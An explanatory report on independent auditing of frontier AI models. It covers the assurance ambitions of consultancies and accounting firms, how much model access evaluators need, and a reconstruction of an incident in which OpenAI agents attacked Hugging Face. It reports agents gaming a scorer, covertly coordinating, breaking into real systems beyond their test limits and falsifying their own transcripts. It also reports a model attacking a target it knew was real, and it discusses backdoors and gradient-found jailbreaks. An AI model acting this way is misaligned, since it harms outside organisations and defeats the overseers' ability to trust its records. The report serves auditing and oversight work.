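In June 2025, the accounting firms Deloitte, EY and PwC were frank about their limits but told the Financial Times that they were preparing to sell assurance over AI systems, such as self-driving cars and software that detects cancer (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). PwC was already checking whether clients' chatbots answered accurately and without bias. This work is useful, but it does not come close to establishing whether a frontier model would deceive its developer.

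Pragasen Morgan, EY's UK technology risk leader, said the industry was "still quite a way away" from giving unequivocal assurance over an AI model, and he didn't think any of the Big Four firms was ready to do so. He said that models change over time and may react differently to the same situation, and that a firm could face large liabilities if a product it had vouched for went wrong.

None of the four appears to have announced in 2026 that it can now give such assurance over a frontier model. They may have made progress privately, so Morgan's statement may not reflect their present position. The assurance he ruled out was also very ambitious, and an accounting firm that declined to vouch for a model could still confirm that a developer ran the tests its own policy required. Morgan's worry about liability is somewhat reassuring. A firm that expects to be held liable for its mistakes has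 a reason to check carefully, though it also has a reason to word its conclusions so narrowly that they are of little use.

### How few specialists there are

CNBC notes that METR and Vals AI have small teams, while the developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR assigned two employees and a contractor to its investigation of how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC the field was "not robust enough right now".

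A newer non-profit's budget gives an idea of what growth would cost. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) to promote independent audits. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years, which is about $460,000 per person per year, including overheads. At that rate, METR's recent $71 million in commitments would support 50 people for about three years. If Accenture spent $200 million a year on evaluators, which it hasn't said it will do, it could support more than 400.

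That is the best argument for bringing in a large firm. But Accenture can't hire 400 experienced evaluators if there aren't that many. It would have to train people, which takes time, or recruit from METR and its peers. Recruiting would leave the total number of evaluators about the same, with more of them working for a company that sells Claude.

### What an evaluator's mistake can cost

Specialists make technical mistakes too. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems during tests run by Irregular. The test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models were told they had no internet access, so the models largely treated real systems as part of the exercise.

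The incidents caused limited damage. In the worst of Anthropic's three, Claude got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported Google's confirmation that Gemini had broken into three company systems. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, recorded Meta's statement that its model had compromised another organisation.

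Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but nobody noticed until late July, when the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July, and OpenAI says Irregular informed it two days later. So a client caught the evaluator's mistake, and a client with less expertise might never have caught it. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble, so the mistake also left it less time for safety testing.

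The companies describe the cause differently. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular and admits that both could have checked the connections and monitored the runs better. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it were responsible. OpenAI (2026) attributes its incident to a misconfigured testing environment, though it promised to review how it agrees the terms of such tests. Irregular says it provided internet access unintentionally. It blames "human oversight" for a fictional company name that matched a real website, and notes that developers typically expect results within 48 to 72 hours.

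The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised Irregular's account as "spin" because it added nothing to the earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents. The account also seems to conflict with Anthropic's. Irregular traces the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario", whereas Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean that the scenarios shared an environment, but it doesn't explain this.

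Constantin argues that four developers losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do, whereas one faulty environment points to a problem with managing a supplier. This is mostly right, but Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and a supplier cannot be solely to blame for that.

A consultancy might well have avoided Irregular's mistake. Checking whether a machine can reach the internet or whether a company name is already in use doesn't require understanding neural networks, and large technology firms do such checks every day. But a case at UK AISI suggests that careful engineering would not be enough. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access to make a test realistic, without telling them exactly how they could use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and another developer's models then acted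 outside the permitted boundaries in 19 instances. UK AISI detected this through monitoring three days into the test and contained it within about an hour. To prevent it, the testers would have had to predict what very capable agents do with a loosely worded permission, which takes experience with such agents.

A faulty test can also produce misleading results, and a developer may release a model based on them before anyone finds the fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* advises customers to ask whether an evaluator that found a configuration error months later could identify which of their runs it affected.

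### Why expertise comes with ties

According to a Fortune article (2026) arguing for independent verification, most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. The article also maintains that technical talent isn't what's missing, and mentions METR as an example of where to find it. Both claims can be true, since many of METR's people learned their trade at the developers, as did Brundage.

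AVERI shows how hard it is to avoid all ties to the companies. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, and Brundage says it took no compensation for its audit work with Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But it accepts donations from developers' current and former employees below executive level. Brundage told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. He may be right about their motives, and they are useful contacts for an auditor, but they may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited.

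Specialists that sell their services have a conflict of interest when the developers they test are also their clients. Leonard Tang, who runs the red-teaming firm Haize Labs, told Sherwood News that AI needs outside testers who are "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest", but OpenAI paid Haize Labs for its red-teaming.

Evaluators may also hope to work for a developer later. Someone who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years has a reason to soften criticism of Claude now. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it could deter some of the best candidates for evaluation jobs.

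Consultancies form ties with AI developers by learning to install their models. Anthropic requires firms in the top tier of its partner network to have 1,000 certified practitioners, according to its *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). Bain joined that tier after giving Claude to its 19,000 employees. *Big Four weighing up new AI audit offerings* (2025) reports that the large accounting firms also have many partnerships with AI suppliers. These ties serve the public poorly, because fitting Claude into a bank's workflow takes different skills from finding out whether Claude hides its intentions. A consultancy can therefore become commercially entangled with a developer without gaining the expertise that makes METR worth the risk.

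For some tasks, though, reviewers can be both skilled and independent. Many people who have never worked with an AI company can check security controls or interview staff about a skipped test. Skill and independence conflict most in tasks that few people outside the developers know how to do, such as drawing out a model's capabilities, examining its internals and looking for hidden aims.

### Lessons from aircraft and nuclear plants

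Governments face similar trade-offs in other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a study by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues for the 2024 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, compares how authorities oversee nine areas to work out which AI audits governments should do themselves. The areas are the airworthiness of civil aircraft; the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors; medical software; radio devices; listed companies' accounts; securities; and large online platforms.

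The researchers scored each case on factors such as the severity and uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking, the sensitivity of the information and the concentration of the market. Their measures were crude. For example, they used salaries to estimate how rare the auditors' skills were and counted news results to gauge public concern. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where these risks and difficulties were greater and a few companies dominated the market. Public bodies are heavily involved in auditing aircraft safety and nuclear cybersecurity, while private firms do most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts.

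The study turns this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. Unless the risks are well understood and the test is standardised, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms make more sense when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the first two answers.

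For frontier AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that require white-box access (a view of the model's internal workings) or something close to it. They would have private auditors, under public oversight, do most governance and security checks and some black-box tests, in which the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

The study's division of work is nearly the reverse of what Anthropic announced for Accenture. Anthropic gave Faculty red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests, but under the study's approach a public body would do or commission much of that work. Anthropic's list left out reviews of company procedures, which private firms could do under the study's approach and which consultancies are good at.

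The study doesn't rule out using private firms, even for critical work, if a public body appoints them. An auditor that wants more work then has a reason to do the job well rather than please the company it examines. Stein and colleagues concede that many publicly appointed auditors still have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also sell consulting.

The study estimates that public bodies in a jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff, and up to a dozen auditors to gather evidence on a single threat. Technical specialists make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, which suggests that a government would have to recruit mostly specialists.

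The evidence supports the general approach better than the details. The AIES study shows who audits what, but doesn't measure how well they do it. It assumes that a good match between auditor and industry makes audits effective, which nine cases can't establish. The staffing estimate is presented as rough, and it is based on a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024 that has since grown a great deal. There is also a case for not relying too heavily on governments, which the incident at UK AISI seems to support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which shares a co-author, Robert Trager, with the AIES study, favours private auditors partly so that oversight won't depend on government expertise alone.

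### Would a mixed team help?

A large firm could take the contract and bring in specialists for the parts it can't do. Accenture might check security and procedures, supply transcript readers and carry the legal liability, while METR or Apollo tested the model. The specialists would spend less time on administration, and no organisation would need every skill.

If a large firm subcontracted the work to specialists, it would still hold the contract and probably write the summary. Its commercial ties would therefore affect how the specialists' findings were presented to the public, even if the specialists had no such ties. The specialists would also want the next subcontract, so they would have a second organisation to please. And the large firm would need enough expertise to recognise poor work, which is the expertise it was trying to hire.

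Each extra organisation also adds room for error. Even with only two organisations involved, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about something as basic as an internet connection. A mixed team would have to write down who controls the test environment, what the model may access and who watches it.

For the most demanding tests, Stein and colleagues suggest another mixed team of government officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. The developer's staff would know the model best, but it is strange to let a company help examine itself. Its staff could instead answer questions and help with the equipment without a say in the conclusions.

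A specialist should probably lead when the question is how the model behaves, and hire the consultancy for engineering and extra staff. The consultancy could lead when the question is whether the company followed its procedures. Either way, the specialists should sign and publish their own findings so that readers can compare them with the lead firm's summary.

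## How much access does an evaluator need?

Even a skilled evaluator can only judge what the developer lets them see, and how much they need to see depends on the claim they are checking. They can ask a chatbot how to build a bomb to see whether it refuses, but they will probably have to look at a model's training to find out whether it taught the model to deceive people.

### Six levels of access

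At the first level, black-box access, the evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. This is enough to find out whether the model helps a user who asks for something dangerous. A developer can make black-box access much more informative without revealing the model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes in black-box access the ability to switch off the filters around a model, to read its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and to use a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. With these, an evaluator can tell whether a model that doesn't do a task is capable of it.

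The next level adds output probabilities. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability and then picking one. An evaluator who sees these probabilities can directly calculate how likely a rare answer is, at least for a wording they have already thought of. Without them, the evaluator has to run the model repeatedly and see what comes up. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need roughly 30,000 attempts to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once.

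Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it works. They can help show whether a model represents information that its answers don't reveal. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who reads only the answers can collect cases where the model doesn't seem to do this. An auditor who can also examine the activations would have stronger evidence that the model won't pander if the activations couldn't be used to tell whether the user is liberal or conservative.

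A fourth level lets the evaluator use the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. The evaluator can then test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. The weights also let an evaluator calculate gradients, which indicate how to change an input to make the model more likely to fail. This full access is called white-box access, and partial access to a model's internals is usually called grey-box access.

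Training data and checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) can reveal when a bad tendency appeared and whether training rewarded it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine the training tasks, the reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs, because tests of the finished model could miss scheming. OpenAI has agreed to show Apollo some of this material, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

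Logs, documents and staff can help an evaluator establish what the company knew about a problem and what it did. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR investigates incidents by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Such access can also support broader conclusions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its staff examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies use them. They concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Testing a model in isolation could hardly have supported this conclusion, which depends partly on what the company lets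 its agents do.

A higher level of access doesn't always include the lower ones. An investigator may read every log of an incident without ever querying the model responsible. Access to the logs also doesn't guarantee enough time to read them. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

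### Are outputs enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which lets an evaluator query a model but not inspect its workings, can't support a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones might cause trouble. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. And an evaluator who can only query the finished product can't separate the model's behaviour from that of its filters.

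With white-box access, an evaluator can use gradients to search for failures automatically, often finding strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would never think to try. Attackers can sometimes use these methods without access to the target model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box attack on an openly available model and then trying the result on the closed ones. An evaluator with black-box access could do the same, but it would be strange to require this workaround when the developer could provide the gradients.

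Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. It provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves in practice, works regardless of what is inside the model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access is insufficient, since it can still be necessary. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs more.

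Some of the most direct evidence that auditors sometimes need more access comes from an auditing game, an exercise in which teams look for a problem that the organisers know is there. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite this result as background to their own experiments. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison can't show which made the difference. It also can't show whether the other team would have succeeded with more queries or more time.

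### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure trade-offs of this kind. They trained a "probe", a small neural network that does the auditor's job, such as deciding whether a reply is a lie. They then varied three resources:

1. Access, meaning how far into the model the probe could see. It started with the output alone, then gained the output scores or probabilities, then the hidden layers one by one, working back from the output towards the input.
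2. Data, meaning the number of queries to the model. This has nothing to do with seeing the model's training data.
3. Computing power, which they represented by the size of the probe.

The researchers trained probes for every combination of access depth and number of queries, and repeated each one 64 times with different random conditions. They could then draw curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve connects deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor who is refused deep access can ask for more queries instead. If no such curve exists, extra queries won't make up for the missing access.

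The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. A gap of 1 would mean, for example, that a model approves every applicant from one group and none from the other. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Larger probes cut the average error in the estimates by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

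Data mattered more here because the fairness gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the difficulty is collecting enough of them. With four queries, the auditor sees two people from each group, and one unusual yes-or-no answer shifts that group's average by 0.5, compared with 0.02 with 100 queries. Computing power helped because the probe has to learn how to estimate the gap well from the answers. Seeing how the model arrived at each answer adds little to collecting the data or learning to estimate from it.

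The second task was to catch a developer that manipulates its answers. The auditor asks how the model treats one applicant, and the developer reports the model's response to a different applicant. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers. To make the deception hard to spot, they chose a similar applicant who got the opposite decision with similar confidence. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. On this measure, called AUROC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

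A probe given only the model's yes or no scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. Adding the raw score behind the decision raised the average result by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. With full access, the average was about 0.69 across all budgets, including very small ones.

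Access was decisive because a bare "yes" is a plausible answer for almost any applicant. To detect that the answer belongs to a different applicant, the probe would have to predict what the model should have said, which amounts to reconstructing the model. Activations contain information about the input that produced them. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information about the applicant that later layers discard. Extra queries helped only once the probe's data contained a mismatch it could learn from, and the gains largely stopped after about 100 queries per model.

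### Why more access didn't always help with lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models, which anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B (the numbers are sizes in billions of parameters). In some conversations, the instructions told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if, under those instructions, the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply, but not the instruction to lie.

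Access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the output, raised the average AUROC by 0.13, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with 100 conversations and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 conversations, the score rose to 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 conversations. So a developer could apparently give an auditor most of the benefit of full access by sharing one layer, which is a much smaller concession.

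The same probes did considerably worse on other kinds of lie. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a question from a user who had expressed harmful intentions. In another, it gave a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions. In a third, it claimed the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the lies they were trained on but only 0.67 on the new ones. They did no better than chance on the answers changed under pressure, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral.

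For that kind of lie, the probe did best when it saw a summary of the output probabilities, and modestly worse as it gained hidden layers. Training on more conversations also tended to lower performance on new lies, usually by 0.015 to 0.028. Goyal and colleagues think the probes were overfitting, or learning details peculiar to their training examples. The summary contains just eight numbers, so it offers few such details to learn. A hidden layer contains far more, possibly including signs that someone had told the model to lie. A probe might learn to detect that instruction and treat it as a sign of lying in general. The results on Llama fit this explanation, because the probes did best on the false self-descriptions, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie.

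This matters for alignment assessments because the lies that worry people most are the ones a model was not instructed to tell. An evaluator with deep access and a detector that scores 0.99 on instructed lies could miss these and still give a very confident report.

### Do the results carry over to frontier models?

The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 1,000 parameters each, so we can infer almost nothing about a frontier model from the exact figures. The reasons behind those figures should apply more broadly. In a model of any size, a fairness gap is a property of the outputs, and an answer alone doesn't show which computation produced it. A frontier developer could secretly send an evaluator's queries to a safer version of its model, and an evaluator who saw only the answers might never notice.

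An evaluator with the weights could more simply run the model and compare the answers. Goyal and colleagues didn't test this, because their levels of access stop at activations. They also didn't test access to training data, documents or staff. Their simulated developer swapped one response for another but passed on that response's real activations. A developer that faked the activations too would be harder to catch.

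The language models are closer to the frontier, but the evidence comes from one task and an existing set of conversations. Results also differed a lot among the four models. With only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.21. On Gemma, the text-only score was 0.91, and full access added 0.08. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore not suit another.

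Another difficulty is that the researchers knew which replies were lies, because they had set the model up to lie. Nobody has a confirmed list of a frontier model's hidden aims to check results against, and a frontier model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The study's contour maps also use the best of the 64 runs at each point, while a real auditor couldn't know which of their attempts was the best. A better method than these probes might achieve more with the same access, though. The study is good evidence that the access an auditor needs depends on the claim, but weak evidence about how much access any particular claim about a frontier model requires.

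### Access for dangerous-capability evaluations

Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy is a more practical guide for claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. It separates time, access to the model and information about the model, each of which a developer can grant or withhold, and combines them into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
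| AL1 | Outputs, including those of checkpoints and versions without refusals or filters | System prompt, broad topics in the training data, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
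| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The taxonomy is meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the code's "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, but accept that others may interpret the code differently. They had to rely on public information about the access developers allow.

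The January 2026 paper reported no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model. It described AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Yet ordinary practice often fell short of AL1, even if only in the time evaluators were given. Outside evaluators had a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio had five business days with Astra.

Charnock and colleagues mostly doubt that one form of access can replace another, but their view is more compatible with the trade-offs that Goyal and colleagues measured than it first seems. They agree that output probabilities can partly compensate for a short deadline, because an evaluator who has them needs fewer samples to reach a reliable result. But they expect backdoors to remain very hard to find from outputs, even for someone who has the whole training dataset. Substitution seems to work when the extra resource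 provides more of the same evidence, and to fail when the outputs don't contain the evidence.

Some forms of access are also of little use without others. A developer could comply with a generous-sounding agreement by handing over thousands of pages of internal reports, but evaluators with a week to finish won't have time to read them.

### What METR asked for

In October 2026, METR proposed a method for assessing the alignment of a developer's AI agents, to understand the worst outcomes the agents could plausibly cause. Mother Jones quotes METR's request that outside experimenters "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to" that of an employee studying similar questions. That access includes the training code and the company's simulation tools.

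METR was asking to run its own experiments as well as inspect the results of the developer's. Suppose it suspected that one training task had taught an agent to cheat. With the training code and enough computing power, it might repeat part of the training without that task and see whether the cheating disappeared. If it had only documents, it would have to ask the developer to run the experiment and then trust the answer.

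An employee's access is a sensible standard, because a developer that gives its own researchers certain tools can't easily claim that outsiders could answer the same questions without them. But METR wrote "ideally", so it seems to have been describing a goal, not a condition for taking part. Its October proposal followed a July note on its website about how outsiders could investigate incidents and what access they might need. When OpenAI announced its own programme in November, it acknowledged that METR's work there would be "less expansive" than the October proposal.

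Even an employee's access wouldn't settle whether a model is aligned. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Developers' own researchers face this problem despite having full access. This is a reason to be modest about what evaluators can conclude, but it doesn't justify giving them less access.

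### Why developers hold back

Developers have several reasons to limit access, including protecting trade secrets. Even output probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and architecture, and training data reveals choices that competitors would want to copy. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This is a concern with Accenture, which hopes to evaluate several developers.

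Security is probably the more serious worry. An evaluator who learns how to get past a model's filters has information that criminals would want, and stolen weights would let someone use the model without filters. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A large consultancy may be better equipped to defend against such attacks than a small non-profit.

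Privacy matters mainly for logs, which can contain customers' conversations. Supervising visitors and answering their questions also takes time from employees who are often busy preparing a release.

Developers can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's white-box tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could write their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The interface is hard to design because someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of harmless-looking numbers. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

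Another solution is for evaluators to work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR's team does at Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Other industries have long used on-site inspection. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. However, if evaluators use company devices, the developer may be able to see what they open and guess what they suspect before they have finished.

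*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive documents on site to only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. It also suggests that AI could summarise information too sensitive to share directly. Greenblatt's experience is a reason to be cautious about such summaries, particularly if the auditors can't check them against the original. A developer can often remove customers' names and other identifying details from a log before sharing it.

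Secrecy is therefore a better reason to set conditions on access than to refuse it. Developers already trust large numbers of employees with this information, and Casper and colleagues note that employees may be more likely than evaluators to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. Developers have the strongest case for keeping weights on their own servers, and few evaluations would require moving them. Their case for refusing interviews and records of past decisions is the weakest, because their main worry there may be embarrassment.

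### The minimum for each kind of claim

No agreed standard says what access each claim requires. Given the evidence so far, these seem like reasonable minimums:

| Claim | Minimum access |
|---|---|
| The product refuses harmful requests from ordinary users | Outputs of the released product |
| The model treats two groups of people alike | Outputs, with many queries and enough computing power to analyse them |
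| The model lacks a dangerous capability | Outputs without refusals or filters, the raw chain of thought, and fine-tuning |
| The safeguards withstand determined attackers | The filters' responses and details of how they work, with permission to test them separately from the model |
| The reported answers come from the model the developer names | Activations, or permission to run the weights on the developer's servers |
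| Training did not reward deception | Checkpoints, training data, reward signals, and records of changes the developer made along the way |
| The model has no hidden aims | Everything in the row above, plus activations, fine-tuning and logs of the model's use inside the company |
| The company followed its own safety procedures | Documents, logs, and interviews with staff whom the evaluator chooses |

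Some of the table's entries are debatable. Charnock and colleagues would accept a capability test without fine-tuning for a minor update. For hidden aims, the table gives the minimum access needed for an informed opinion, since Cotra's objection means that no amount of access would yet let an evaluator rule them out.

Checking procedures, the job that suits consultancies best, requires almost no access to the model. But Faculty's alignment assessments and safeguard tests require some of the deepest access in the table. If Faculty turns out to have little more than the model's outputs, it could still report credibly on what Claude refuses to do, but its claims about Claude's hidden aims would deserve little weight.

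## What have evaluators been allowed to see and publish?

Evaluators usually have to negotiate with developers over what they may see and publish. Faculty's terms appear to be unpublished, so the best guide to the terms a consultancy might get is what other evaluators got in the second half of 2026. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which gave outsiders access after its agents attacked another company.

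### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. Each task gave an agent a piece of software and told it to break in through one particular flaw. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages in it.

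Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. Many of them had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the "flag", a piece of data that is supposed to prove a successful break-in. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, so they kept looking. (OpenAI apparently never built that check, so they could have just submitted the flag.)

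On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day about 700 agents joined an attack on the company's servers, mainly to look for clues about the scorer. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents also learned to falsify their own transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. The researchers found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all of these entries looked like small experiments.

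### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

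The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was fair because the impossible tasks made agents more likely to cheat, but it was also the question most likely to reveal a mitigating circumstance.

The agreement excluded how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI had responded properly. OpenAI also set the period the review covered, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The review could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents did to Hugging Face, but little about how OpenAI had managed them. These omissions soon mattered because, ITPro reports, California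 sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The researchers' access improved during the review. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back in early August and again in mid-August, for six days in total. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out in a draft that this set was incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. If the review had ended after two days, the researchers would have seen less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually used.

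OpenAI may simply have wanted an accurate report. But it had agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, so they could have told readers that they had seen only a selection. Evaluators who can report what evidence they are missing have some leverage to obtain it.

The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the researchers could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own staff couldn't use it either. The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

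Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading for the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers caught that omission, but the analysis ran to well over a thousand pages. They could check only part of it and couldn't rule out that the model had lied to them.

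### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the review's general scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed the researchers to quote 30 in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. It also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. These details might well help a competitor, but they are also what an outsider trying to understand the attack would most want to know.

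Readers can at least see where these redactions are. The report begins by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes otherwise. Without that statement, readers could not tell whether the missing material was important.

The other changes are harder to judge. After OpenAI commented on the drafts, the researchers made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits surely improved the report, since outsiders who spend six days on a very complicated incident will get things wrong. For example, the team at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects and learned only on the last visit that it was an agent's name. But most readers will mainly remember the report's emphasis and tone, and nobody outside can compare the drafts with the final version.

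These terms were still better than those in June, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post about that evaluation. In August, OpenAI could remove confidential facts, but the researchers had more say over the rest.

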